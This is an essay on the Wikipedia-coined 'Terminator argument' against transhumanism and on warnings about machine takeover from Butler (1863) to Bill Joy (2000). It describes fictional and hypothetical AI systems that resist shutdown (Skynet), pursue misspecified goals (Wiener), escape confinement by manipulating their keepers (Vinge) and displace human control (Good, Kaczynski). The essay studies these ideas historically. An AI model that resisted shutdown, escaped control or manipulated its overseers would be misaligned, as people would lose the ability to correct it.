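# The "Terminator argument" against transhumanism and early critiques of superintelligence

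## What the "Terminator argument" refers to

The "Terminator argument" is the objection that the technologies transhumanists favour, including thinking machines, could destroy humanity. The name comes from a heading that volunteer editors used around 2010 in Wikipedia's article *Transhumanism*. It alludes to the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer network starts a nuclear war. Scholars do not appear to have adopted the name. The worry is much older than the heading, and the people who share it disagree about which technology is dangerous and what to do about it.

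### Transhumanism and its opponents

Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to extend human abilities and lifespan far beyond their present limits. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, and futurists in the United States began to organise the present movement in the 1980s. In 1990 the philosopher Max More described transhumanism as a class of philosophies that aim at a "posthuman condition". A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or made by them, whose abilities far exceed those of any present human, so both altered people and artificial minds can count as posthuman.

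In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) to make transhumanism a respectable subject for science and public policy. In *Transhumanism in Film*, a master's thesis in bioethics, May (2014) contrasts the WTA with the less academic Extropy Institute, a meeting place for futurists that More had helped to found in 1992. The WTA adopted a Transhumanist Declaration. In May's summary, its signatories hold that individuals should be free to enhance themselves and that we should promote the well-being of sentient beings of any origin, including minds that people might build. The WTA renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008.

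The association's list of frequently asked questions, as quoted on Wikipedia, gave two definitions of transhumanism. The first describes a movement that wants to eliminate ageing, greatly enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities, and make the means widely available. The second describes a field of study that includes the "potential dangers" of the technologies concerned. Critics who raised those dangers were therefore raising a subject that transhumanists had already included in their own definition.

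Some of the technologies that transhumanists support already exist, such as biotechnology and information technology. The 2010 editors classed others as hypothetical: mind uploading (the transfer of a person's mind to a computer), artificial intelligence and superintelligence. Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. A program that beats every chess player would not qualify unless it also outdid the best engineers, lawyers and generals at their own work. One current within the movement, singularitarianism, champions the arrival of such machines. Its followers advocate deliberate action to bring about a "technological singularity", an upheaval of very rapid technical change that might alter human nature, and to make sure that it is safe.

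An existential risk is one that would end humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. The definition covers a world in which people survive but can never recover or develop further, but not a war that kills billions and leaves survivors who rebuild. Wikipedia's editors filed an objection to transhumanism under this concept, which came from a leading transhumanist. They cited a paper that Bostrom published in 2002, four years after he co-founded the WTA.

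The movement's best-known opponents were conservatives and environmentalists. Among conservatives, the bioethicist Leon Kass feared for institutions and practices he thought fundamental to civilised society. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea, because changing human nature might undermine the equality on which liberal democracy rests. Among environmentalists, Bill McKibben argued in *Enough* (2003) that limits such as ageing give human choices their meaning, and he cited Ming China, Tokugawa Japan and the Amish as societies that had benefited from renouncing technologies. The activist Jeremy Rifkin worried that genetic engineering would blur the boundary between human beings and artefacts. Transhumanists called both groups "bioconservatives" or, more pejoratively, "bioluddites".

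These critics mostly object to what transhumanism would do to people if it succeeded, and a transhumanist can reply that enhanced lives would be good lives. That reply does not address the Terminator argument, which depends only on the possibility that no one will survive, and not on any view of human nature or the value of a long life.

### The label and what stood under it

A printed copy of the Wikipedia article, dated 5 February 2010, lists nine objections in its chapter on controversy. Each has a serious title and a nickname in brackets.

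| Objection | Nickname | Origin of the nickname | The complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasibility | Futurehype | Max Dublin's book of 1992 | Forecasts of radical change will fail as earlier ones did |
| Hubris | Playing God | A common phrase | People should not take God's place, or tamper with organisms too complex to predict |
| Contempt for the flesh | Fountain of Youth | A legend | The wish to escape the body is a fantasy born of the fear of death |
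| Trivialization of human identity | Enough | McKibben's book of 2003 | A life without limits loses its meaning |
| Genetic divide | Gattaca | A film of 1997 | The rich will buy better genes |
| Threats to morality and democracy | Brave New World | Aldous Huxley's novel of 1932 | Altered human beings will no longer be equal or autonomous |
| Dehumanization | Frankenstein | Mary Shelley's novel of 1818 | Biotechnology will produce beings that are half person, half product |
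| Specter of coercive eugenicism | Eugenics Wars | A fictional war in *Star Trek* | Forced sterilisation and genetic discrimination will return |
| Existential risks | Terminator | The films that began in 1984 | The technologies could destroy humanity |

Six of the nine nicknames are titles of books or films. The editors explained at the start of the chapter that novels and films, although they present imagined worlds rather than philosophical analyses, serve as "touchstones for some of the more formal arguments". By November 2011 this remark had a footnote, which, judging by the numbering, cites *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) by James Hughes, a former executive director of the WTA. If so, the source for linking the critics' arguments to fiction was a defender of transhumanism. Such nicknames let readers grasp the fear at once, but they are a poor guide to who argued what, and the mismatch is large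 in the Terminator section.

In Wikipedia's text of November 2011, that section opens with Bill Joy, a computer scientist who warned in 2000 that people would probably cause their own extinction by developing the technologies transhumanists favour. Its example is "grey goo", a swarm of tiny self-copying robots that escapes control and eats whole ecosystems. The section then covers the activist Kalle Lasn, who wanted to give up high technology altogether because he thought it bound to serve corporations at the expense of society and nature. The astronomer Martin Rees saw as much risk of disaster in advanced science as opportunity for progress, but he asked for tighter security rather than a halt. Advocates of the precautionary principle favour slow progress or none in potentially dangerous fields. According to the section, some of them thought that AI and robotics might bring forms of cognition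 that threaten human life. The section mentions Skynet, the computer network of the *Terminator* films, only after this, in a single sentence. That sentence describes Skynet as a "malignant" superintelligence that starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity, and as an example that people in the debate have often cited.

The rest of the section mainly presents the transhumanist defence. Transhumanists, the editors write, do not rule out particular restrictions, but they find general precaution unrealistic and sometimes counter-productive. The science historian James Burke supports their position less clearly. He examined several views on technological change, including precaution and limits on open inquiry, and doubted that some of them were practical. But he also concluded that continuing research and development as at present has its own hazards, such as a disorienting rate of change and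 the depletion of the planet's resources. Near the end, the section describes Bostrom's proposal of "differential technological development", in which planners would try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, holding back harmful ones and speeding up those that protect against the others.

Despite its heading, this section is mostly about subjects other than robots. Only two of its nineteen sentences concern thinking machines, and only the one about Skynet describes a hostile machine. Grey goo has no mind or hostile intent, Lasn's complaint is about corporate power, and the subtitle of Rees's book names terror, error and environmental disaster.

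The support for the Skynet sentence is also weak. In the 2010 print of the Wikipedia article, its only source is note 119, a web page by Dale Layman entitled *Robowatch 2002: Mankind At The Brink*. The editors credited the page to the London Diplomatic Academy and dated their retrieval 23 January 2007. In the 2011 text the note is number 127. The section's eight notes run in the same order in both versions, from 113 to 120 and from 121 to 128, so this is very probably the same source. Someone had also changed "been cited" to "often been cited", but one web page can show only that one writer cited Skynet, and the editors named nobody else.

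It is unclear who coined the label or when. It already appears in the February 2010 print, and the 2007 retrieval date applies to the source for Skynet, not to the heading. At least one blog copied the whole article, including the nicknames, but no independent scholarly use has been found. The film itself does appear separately in academic writing on transhumanism. May groups *The Terminator* with *2001: A Space Odyssey* under artificial intelligence and the joining of humans with machines, and he draws questions of justice, personhood and perfection from the films he studies. The question of whether a cyborg could be a person is separate from the danger of a computer killing everyone.

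By 2017 the article no longer used the nickname or mentioned Joy and Skynet. It kept the plain heading "Existential risks" and, under it, the discussion of Rees, the precautionists and Bostrom's reply. The label had not returned by 2026. The safest reading is that "Terminator argument" was an editor's name for a family of arguments, used for some years on one website.

### Skynet in the films of 1984 and 1991

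James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) is set mostly in Los Angeles in the year of its release. A machine in human form arrives from 2029 to kill Sarah Connor, a waitress whose future son John will lead the human resistance. Kyle Reese, a soldier from the same future, comes to protect her. He explains that the military had entrusted its defences to a powerful new computer network, which became intelligent, came to see all people as a threat, not just the enemy, and decided within a microsecond to exterminate them. After the nuclear war, machines hunted the survivors or forced them to work in camps, until John Connor taught people to fight back. By 2029 the humans have won, and the machines' side sends the killer after his mother as a last resort.

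*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), also by Cameron, changes the account of Skynet's origin and adds detail. Cyberdyne Systems, a contractor, develops a revolutionary processor. Bombers fitted with the company's computers fly without crews and with a perfect record, so the government funds Skynet. The system goes into service on 4 August 1997 and takes over strategic defence from humans. It learns at an ever faster rate and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet then fires American missiles at Russia because it calculates that the Russian counter-attack will eliminate its enemies at home, and three billion people die.

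Both versions follow the pattern of the machine revolt, in which machines turn against their makers, but the causes differ. In the 1984 film a computer classes people as a threat, while in the 1991 film people become a threat to it by trying to turn it off. The encyclopedia's "malignant" network fits the 1984 film better. The motive in the 1991 film does not require malice, since a system can complete almost any task more easily if nobody turns it off. Theorists later generalised this point as instrumental convergence.

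In the second film, Sarah Connor and her allies try to prevent the disaster by finding Miles Dyson, the engineer behind the processor, and telling him what it will lead to. He agrees to destroy his work, and they blow up the laboratory. Dyson can inspect a machine from the future that his research helped to bring about, but critics who ask real engineers to abandon a technology have no such evidence and have to argue from probabilities.

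### The argument in five steps

None of the writers the editors grouped under this label gives a complete argument against thinking machines in that section. The following version is an editorial reconstruction from the section and the films, and it should not be attributed to any of these writers.

1. Transhumanists promote the building of machines that would think far better than people do.
2. Such machines could act against people, who would be unable to stop them.
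3. The loss would outweigh any benefit that the machines could bring.
4. No safeguard is reliable except not building them.
5. Therefore the transhumanist programme should stop.

The premise that transhumanists promote such machines was broadly true of the movement in 2010, although singularitarians openly wanted a safe version. The films don't support this premise, since they contain no transhumanists. In them, a contractor builds Skynet for a military that wants reliable weapons. If states and companies have their own reasons to build thinking machines, ending transhumanism would not stop them.

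Skynet matters to the argument mainly as an illustration of the claim that machines could act against people who could not stop them. This requires only that the machines' actions conflict with what people need and that people have lost the means to correct them, not that the machines hate anyone. The films show the conflict better than the helplessness, because the resistance wins. A superintelligence in the strict sense would presumably not lose a war to guerrillas living in ruins, so here the films understate the danger that the argument alleges, even though they exaggerate the malice.

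Comparing the loss with the benefit leaves out how likely the loss is. Suppose that building the machines has a chance *p* of causing a loss *L* and otherwise yields a benefit *B*. Building is a bad bet if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. When *L* is the end of humanity, a small *p* may be enough to make building a bad bet, but an arbitrarily small *p* is enough only if *L* is infinite. Not building may also be dangerous. Bostrom's proposal assumes that some technologies protect against others, so let *q* be the chance of an equally great catastrophe that the machines would have prevented. Building is then the worse choice if (*p* − *q*)*L* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. If *L* is vastly larger than *B*, the answer depends almost entirely on whether *p* exceeds *q*, and neither number is known.

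The people named in this section disagree about safeguards. Joy and Lasn wanted certain technologies given up, and could accept something close to the fourth step. Rees, though alarmed, relied on security, and Bostrom on the order in which technologies arrive. Both positions assume that some measure short of abstention can work well enough. The 1991 film favors the pessimists, since its safeguard is an off switch and the attempt to use it starts the war. But a screenwriter can make any safeguard fail. The scene shows one way a safeguard could make matters worse, but gives no reason to think that all of them would.

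The conclusion is also broader than the premises, which concern only thinking machines. Transhumanists also want longer lives, altered genes and implants. Someone could accept all four premises and oppose superintelligence, yet still support life extension. To count against transhumanism as a whole, the argument would have to show that these other technologies are comparably dangerous. The encyclopedia's section used grey goo for this purpose, which took the case further from Skynet.

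## Machines that turn on their makers, in fiction and in early warnings, 1863–1999

People were worrying about thinking machines more than a century before Skynet appeared in film. Most of those who wrote stories, gave lectures or published papers on the subject expected machines to end up in charge, but they disagreed about why. Their disagreement matters for the claim that no safeguard is reliable, because a safeguard against a resentful machine may not work against an obedient one.

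### Dependence and servitude

In June 1863 the Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper The Press ran *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an English emigrant who farmed sheep and later became a novelist. He treated machinery as a new kingdom of life beside the plants and animals. He wrote that watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that machines evolved through their usefulness to people, as animals do through natural selection. People were also giving machines ever more ability to regulate themselves, which he said would one day serve them as intellect serves us. Butler concluded that we were creating our own successors.

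Butler did not expect these successors to attack. People would be to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably live better for it, because the machines would need people to feed and repair them and, above all, to build new ones. The danger he describes in the letter is dependence, as more people every day spend their lives tending machines, until nobody can do without them. The only violence he calls for is by humans, whom he urges to destroy every machine at once, adding that if they find this impossible, their servitude has already begun.

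Some of Butler's letter is a joke (he imagines a fertile union between two steam engines), so it is hard to know how much he meant. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, Muehlhauser (2012) lists the letter as the first account of machine intelligence as an existential risk. That is right only if comfortable domestication counts as the loss of humanity's potential, since the human race survives and even improves in Butler's future. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler described a country that had followed the letter's advice and destroyed all its recent machinery.

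Butler was confident that machines would treat people kindly because they could not reproduce without human help. Karel Čapek used the same dependence in his play *R.U.R.* (1920), with a much worse outcome. The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes artificial workers. Čapek took "robot" from a Czech word for forced labour, and his robots are made of synthetic flesh, not metal. The company sells them in huge numbers as labourers, and governments buy them as soldiers. The robots want nothing at first, but Helena, who pities them, persuades one of the company's scientists to make some of them more like people, and these come to resent their masters. They lead a worldwide rising and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. Their need for people does not restrain them, because they discover it only after the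 killing, when they find that Helena has burned the formula for making more robots.

Muehlhauser summarises *R.U.R.* as a story of robots that grow in power and intelligence and destroy the human race. He leaves out that the robots revolt because they are enslaved and can resent it, a capacity one of their makers added on purpose. If this were the real danger, people could avoid it by not building workers that can suffer, or by not enslaving them.

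### Robots that do as they are told

Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories around 1940, thought writers used the revolt plot out of habit. He called the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex". He argued that people build safeguards into dangerous tools and would do the same for robots. In his fiction, these safeguards are the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first stated in full in "Runaround" (1942). A robot must not harm a person or let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two laws.

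Many of Asimov's robot stories are about how the Laws go wrong. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a company weakens the First Law in a few robots so that they will stop dragging researchers away from mild radiation. An exasperated researcher tells one of them to get lost, and it obeys by hiding among sixty-two identical robots. When the weakened Law causes alarm, one character calls the fear a Frankenstein complex but admits that it has some justification, which is why the First Law exists. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), because the computers that run the world's economy apply the First Law to humanity as a whole, they quietly move their opponents out of positions of influence, and people can no longer direct them.

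Jack Williamson had made a similar idea frightening in *With Folded Hands* (1947), whose machines are directed "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They interfere in every part of human life to do so, and lobotomise people who resist. Muehlhauser reads the story as an early illustration of how hard it is to capture human values in a simple rule. By 1950, fiction contained both machines that harm people out of resentment and machines that harm them through excessive service, but it was mainly the resentful kind that survived in the popular image of the robot.

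### Turing's expectation and Wiener's mechanism

Researchers came to the subject by asking how far a computer could learn. In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on The '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme produced in Manchester. Turing argued against the common view that nobody can make a machine to think for them. He reasoned that once machines began to think, they would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*.

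Turing's forecast depends only on a difference in ability between machines and people. He did not say why machines would want control or what they would do with it. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another remark from the same year, in which Turing allowed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he thought, we should feel "greatly humbled" as a species.

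Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who had founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explained how the harm might come about. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* on 6 May 1960, was based on a lecture he had given in Chicago the previous December. He wanted to refute the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that its makers can therefore correct it at any time. He complained that people who believed this had dismissed Butler's predictions too easily.

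Wiener's evidence was a program that played draughts. It gave numerical weights to features of the board, such as the value and mobility of the pieces. Between games it reviewed past play and adjusted the weights to fit the games it had won. After ten to twenty hours of this, such a program could beat the person who had written it. The programmer knew how the program learned but not what strategy would result, and might not understand that strategy until the game was over. Human criticism of a fast machine can therefore come too late to matter, and an operator with a working off switch may not know in time when to use it. Wiener compared such an operator to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls because his body does not tell him what position he is in.

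This ignorance is dangerous when the machine is pursuing the wrong thing. A bottle factory owner who programs his factory for maximum production may go bankrupt with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener's most serious example was a learning machine that controls nuclear weapons. Its programmers would have to train it on war games because they could not draw on experience of real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might achieve "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival. He recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. Wiener concluded that if we use a machine we cannot interrupt in time, we must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which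 we really desire".

The danger Wiener described requires a goal that differs from what the designers wanted (later theorists would call it a misspecified goal) and a machine too fast for anyone to intervene. The machine doesn't have to hate anyone, be conscious, or be cleverer than people in general. Wiener published this argument 24 years before the first *Terminator* film. He used the same setting, a computer in charge of a nuclear arsenal, but his computer destroys its own country while trying to win a war for it.

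Wiener's second worry was closer to Čapek's. He wrote that slave owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but nobody can have both completely. He thought clever Greek slaves must often have dominated less intelligent Roman masters, and that the dominance Butler foresaw would come nearer as machines improved. The machine in this passage has something like a will of its own, which the bottle factory example does not require. Wiener asked scientists to imagine where their techniques might lead and not to assume that faster was always better, but he did not propose a ban in either case.

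Journalists sometimes conflated the two kinds of danger. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) grouped the sorcerer's apprentice with Frankenstein's monster as expressions of one ancient fear, that human arrogance will overreach itself. But the monster turns on Frankenstein after his maker abandons him, while the broom does exactly what the apprentice asked. Kindness might have saved Frankenstein, but the apprentice needed a better instruction or a quicker way to cancel it.

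### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added a reason why the difference in ability might grow very fast. His argument takes up a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper mostly about how a brain or machine might represent meaning. The steps of the argument are as follows.

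1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
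5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The definition alone does not guarantee an explosion. It guarantees a better designer than any human, but not that much better machines are possible or that each round of design will bring as large a gain as the last. Suppose the first redesign adds an amount *g* to the machine's ability, and each later one adds a fixed fraction *k* of the gain before it. If *k* is less than 1, the total gain never exceeds *g*/(1 − *k*), so at *k* = ½ the machine gains at most 2*g*, however often it redesigns itself. The total gain has no limit only if *k* is 1 or more. Good had already considered such a ceiling in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought it "odds on" that there was none, but gave no argument.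 In the same essay he guessed that machines of this kind would arrive in 1978.

The condition of docility is hard to meet because the machine has to tell us how to control it, so people would need its co-operation to learn how to secure that co-operation. Good's other papers show what he had in mind. He wrote in 1959, as quoted by Muehlhauser, that the outcome could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1962 he expected useful political advice from machines that were properly motivated. Good answered the objection that a machine without feelings cannot have motives by saying that a homing missile behaves as if it had one. He also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead.

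Good nonetheless favoured building an ultraintelligent machine. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. His 1962 essay is cheerful about politics and proposes a single machine under the United Nations, to avoid conflict between rivals. If America and Russia each built one first, he supposed, the two machines might meet at a summit conference and decide to join together, which could lead to world government. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American and Soviet defence computers do link up, and then use their missiles to rule both countries. Good and Jones imagined nearly the same event, but differed on whether the machines' aims would suit people. Good also remarked that it was sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

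By 1970 Good had no faith in the off switch. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, he imagined a machine that recommends its own operators and good pay for them, preferring older men who do not fear for their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots. People who object face ridicule and eventually, possibly, prison. The machine takes over by giving advice that its owners accept, and Good concluded that people should monitor its motivation, as they should with politicians.

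### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a symposium that NASA sponsored in March 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He would be surprised if superhuman intelligence emerged before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because existing models of the future would stop working at that point. He thought science-fiction writers had felt this first, when they tried to write about the far future and could not see past the arrival of superior minds.

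Vinge quoted and accepted Good's argument, but thought Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be our tool, any more than we are the tools of rabbits. He then argued against the available safeguards one at a time.

Vinge argues that a ban would fail because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. He argues that physical confinement would also fail, because the machine would think much faster than its keepers. He compares it to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have almost two years to think for every minute of the jailers' time, and would sooner or later find some "helpful advice" that also happened to set him free. The keepers could refuse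 all advice, but then they would have no reason to keep the machine. In his account, speed and competition would together defeat Asimov's Laws, since rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and people would choose the rivals.

In Vinge's account, the danger comes from a gap in ability and from rivalry between people, and almost not at all from hostility. He listed human extinction as one possible result but found others more frightening, and pointed to the different ways people treat animals. He also described what could prove him wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, computers in 1993 might be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain, and progress in hardware would level off before anything "woke up".

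The argument from competition is the weakest of the three because it assumes that only one party would impose a ban. It explains why a single country would hesitate to stop, but barely addresses what rival governments could agree to do if they all feared the same result. Vinge asserted that progress would continue even if every government feared it. He preferred to guide it, and recommended more work on "intelligence amplification", a transhumanist approach in which people become superhuman through better links with computers. Critics later used the danger he hoped to reduce as an argument against transhumanism.

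### Warwick and the Terminator as a forecast

In the 1990s the film came up in discussions of real robots. In January 1997 Nelson, in *The rise of robo sapiens*, reported that most scientists expected robots and people to coexist helpfully, and told readers to "put all thoughts of the Terminator aside". Two months later the publisher of *March of the Machines* (1997) was advertising the book as a demonstration of how the "Terminator" could become reality. Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, wrote the book. According to the publisher, he had built robots with the brain power of a wasp, would soon reach that of a cat, and might have robots as intelligent as humans in ten years. Warwick wanted an international treaty against the proliferation of such machines.

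Warwick gave a short version of his case in *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), an article published the day after the book. He argued that humans are neither the strongest nor the fastest animals, so they must owe their dominance to intelligence. Machines, he said, would become far more intelligent than humans, even if they never thought in the same way or became conscious, and would therefore dominate humans as humans dominate other animals. He told his readers to prepare for slavery and human farms.

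In the most concrete part of the article, Warwick describes a defence network that answers an attack automatically with missiles or pilotless aircraft. If its owners allow it to be intelligent, it may decide to fire first, especially when the enemy has a similar system. War then becomes a chess game between machines. Warwick rejects the reply that people can always switch a machine off. He argues that doing so in a war would leave their own side defenceless, and that nobody could switch off the internet because everyone depends on it too much. Butler had made the same point about machinery in general 134 years earlier.

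This network resembles Skynet. Warwick's case about the weapons is stronger than his general argument, because he gives a reason for each stage. Both sides want speed, so both hand over decisions, and neither can safely take them back. The general argument infers from one example, human beings, that greater intelligence leads to domination. Intelligence may give a machine the means to dominate, but it does not explain why the machine would use them to farm people. In the book, Warwick suggests part of a motive. Machines may begin with no intention of taking over, but among those that can modify themselves, any that drift towards a will to survive will be more likely to resist being turned off, though this would not explain the farming.

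*In the Mind of the Machine* (Andrew 1999), a review of the revised edition of Warwick's book in the journal *Kybernetes*, noted the publicity that his views and robots had attracted in the press and on the BBC. Salon (1999) introduced him through *The Matrix*, a film in which computers use human beings as living batteries, and presented him as the man who denied that this was only Hollywood fiction. In 2001 a *Kybernetes* review of *Robo Sapiens*, a book about current robots, discussed the revolt in Čapek's play alongside the takeovers that Warwick and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had imagined. The reviewer called that section of the book controversial and its predictions mostly gloomy. The University of Illinois Press promoted its 2004 paperback of *March of the Machines* by saying that Warwick had taken the threat out of fiction and into the real world.

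Transhumanists were divided about Warwick. In October 1999, John Grigg posted a message to the Extropians mailing list, where many of them met, pointing to Thomas Donaldson's review of Warwick's book in a cryonics magazine. Grigg described the review as a rebuttal in his subject line. But his message also includes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not fear the outcome if all of humanity could face the creation of transhuman intelligence with Warwick's enthusiasm.

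## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies, and the replies, 2000–2005

Three years after Warwick asked for a treaty against intelligent machines, Bill Joy called for broader limits on technology. Joy, an engineer with far more standing in the computer industry than Warwick, had developed much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and was co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) could make humans an endangered species, and that people should give up the most dangerous parts of this work. *Wired* ran the essay as its cover story in April 2000, which was a surprise because, as Brown and Duguid (2000) pointed out in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, the magazine had spent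 most of a decade as a cheerleader for the digital age.

### The passage in Kurzweil's book

Joy dated his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. The inventor Ray Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them, and the philosopher John Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), in which people gain near immortality by joining with machines. A long quotation in the book about a much darker future troubled Joy most. The quotation's author, named only on the next page, was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", a former mathematician whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning, and felt he had to confront it.

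Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people can. People then either let the machines make all their own decisions or keep control of them. In the first case, he expects power to pass to the machines gradually, without people deliberately handing it over or the machines seizing it. As society grows more complicated and machines more intelligent, people leave more decisions to the machines because the results are better. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running are too complex for any person to make. The machines are then in effective control, and people depend on them so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

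If people keep control of the machines, Kaczynski expects a tiny elite to hold it. Human labour will no longer be needed, so the rest of the population will be a burden. A ruthless elite may exterminate them. A more humane one may use propaganda and other techniques to lower the birth rate until they die out. A soft-hearted elite may look after everyone, but life will have so little purpose that the elite will have to engineer people to be content with harmless hobbies, reducing them to domestic animals.

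No machine revolts in this passage. The only killers are people, whose machines obey them, and where machines do end up in charge, it is only because they are useful. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet attacks to protect itself when its operators try to shut it down. In Kaczynski's scenario the off switch works, but people depend on the machines too much to dare use it. Building machines with no tendency to preserve themselves would therefore prevent Skynet's attack but do nothing about Kaczynski's problem. Butler had described this kind of dependence in 1863, and later theorists would study it under the name of gradual disempowerment.

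However, the argument does not make clear why the outcome should be bad if the machines' decisions bring better results at every stage. Kaczynski does not quite claim that it would be, only that nobody can guess how such machines might behave and that humanity would be at their mercy. The harm is that people lose the ability to correct the machines' decisions, which matters little while those decisions are good but could be disastrous if they turned bad. Much then depends on whether people keep the skills and spare equipment to run essential services themselves, which Kaczynski does not discuss. They could do so, but it would be hard for any company or country to do alone, because one that spends money on this may lose business or power to one that doesn't.

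Joy treated the passage as a case of unintended consequences, like the overuse of antibiotics, which led to resistant bacteria. The comparison is loose because doctors did not intend or want resistance, whereas the people in Kaczynski's story can watch their dependence grow and still find each step worth taking. Joy also took his worries to Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer who was at peace with the prospect of people merging with robots. Hillis answered that this would happen gradually and people would get used to it, but the people in Kaczynski's story also lose control by getting used to gradual change.

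### Why Joy feared replication more than bombs

Joy's own argument starts from a different danger, self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered organism or a robot, microscopic or full-sized, might copy itself, so one release could grow without further human effort. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had usually needed large operations. Joy expected the new technologies to need none of these, only knowledge, so small groups and even individuals could cause "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit and had no reason to publicise the dangers.

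Joy was alarmed by how quickly self-replicating machines could multiply. Eric Drexler, the engineer who made nanotechnology famous with *Engines of Creation* (1986), imagined a tiny machine that takes 1,000 seconds to build a copy of itself. After ten hours, the population would have doubled 36 times, turning one machine into about 69 billion. In less than two days the copies would outweigh the Earth, although Drexler added that they would run out of chemicals long before then. Joy quoted Drexler's warning that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This is the grey goo scenario that Wikipedia's editors later used as their example. Joy thought a simple laboratory accident could start it.

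John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, made the point about supplies at greater length in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They argue that every replicator depends on its surroundings, and that people have often changed those surroundings to stop one, for example through sanitation. They recall that Thomas Malthus extrapolated a population 256 times larger by 2000, but it grew about sixfold. They also cite the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, who said that artificial replicators work only in carefully controlled conditions.

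The example of Malthus is a fair warning against extrapolating a trend indefinitely. Brown and Duguid also argue that a virus which spreads too efficiently kills its host and so destroys its own means of reproduction. This point is weaker, because it shows that such a replicator would not last, while Joy was worried about what it would destroy before it died out.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, accepted that grey goo was possible but thought an accident less likely than an attack. Careful engineers could avoid self-replication. If they did use it, they could make the machines depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild, keep them in sealed containers, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them working. These precautions would not stop someone who wanted to destroy the biosphere, and Bostrom thought a destructive replicator considerably easier to build than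 a defence against one. He added that states in an arms race might accept designs prone to accidents, as they had accepted nuclear missiles on hair-trigger alert.

In 2004 Drexler himself, writing with Chris Phoenix, argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-living replicators. That year a report from Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone was likely to build them in the foreseeable future. The accident Joy feared then looked less likely than it had in 2000. A deliberate attack is harder to dismiss, because an attacker could choose not to use a safe design.

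### Robots that outcompete people

Joy expected computers in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would make intelligent robots possible. It would then be only "a small step to a robot species" that makes improved copies of itself. He took his account of the likely result from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who foresaw robot industries competing for matter, energy and space and driving up prices. Ordinary people would die because they could not afford to live, not because robots attacked them with weapons. Moravec allowed that governments might tax the robots' output and support everyone in comfort, perhaps for a long time.

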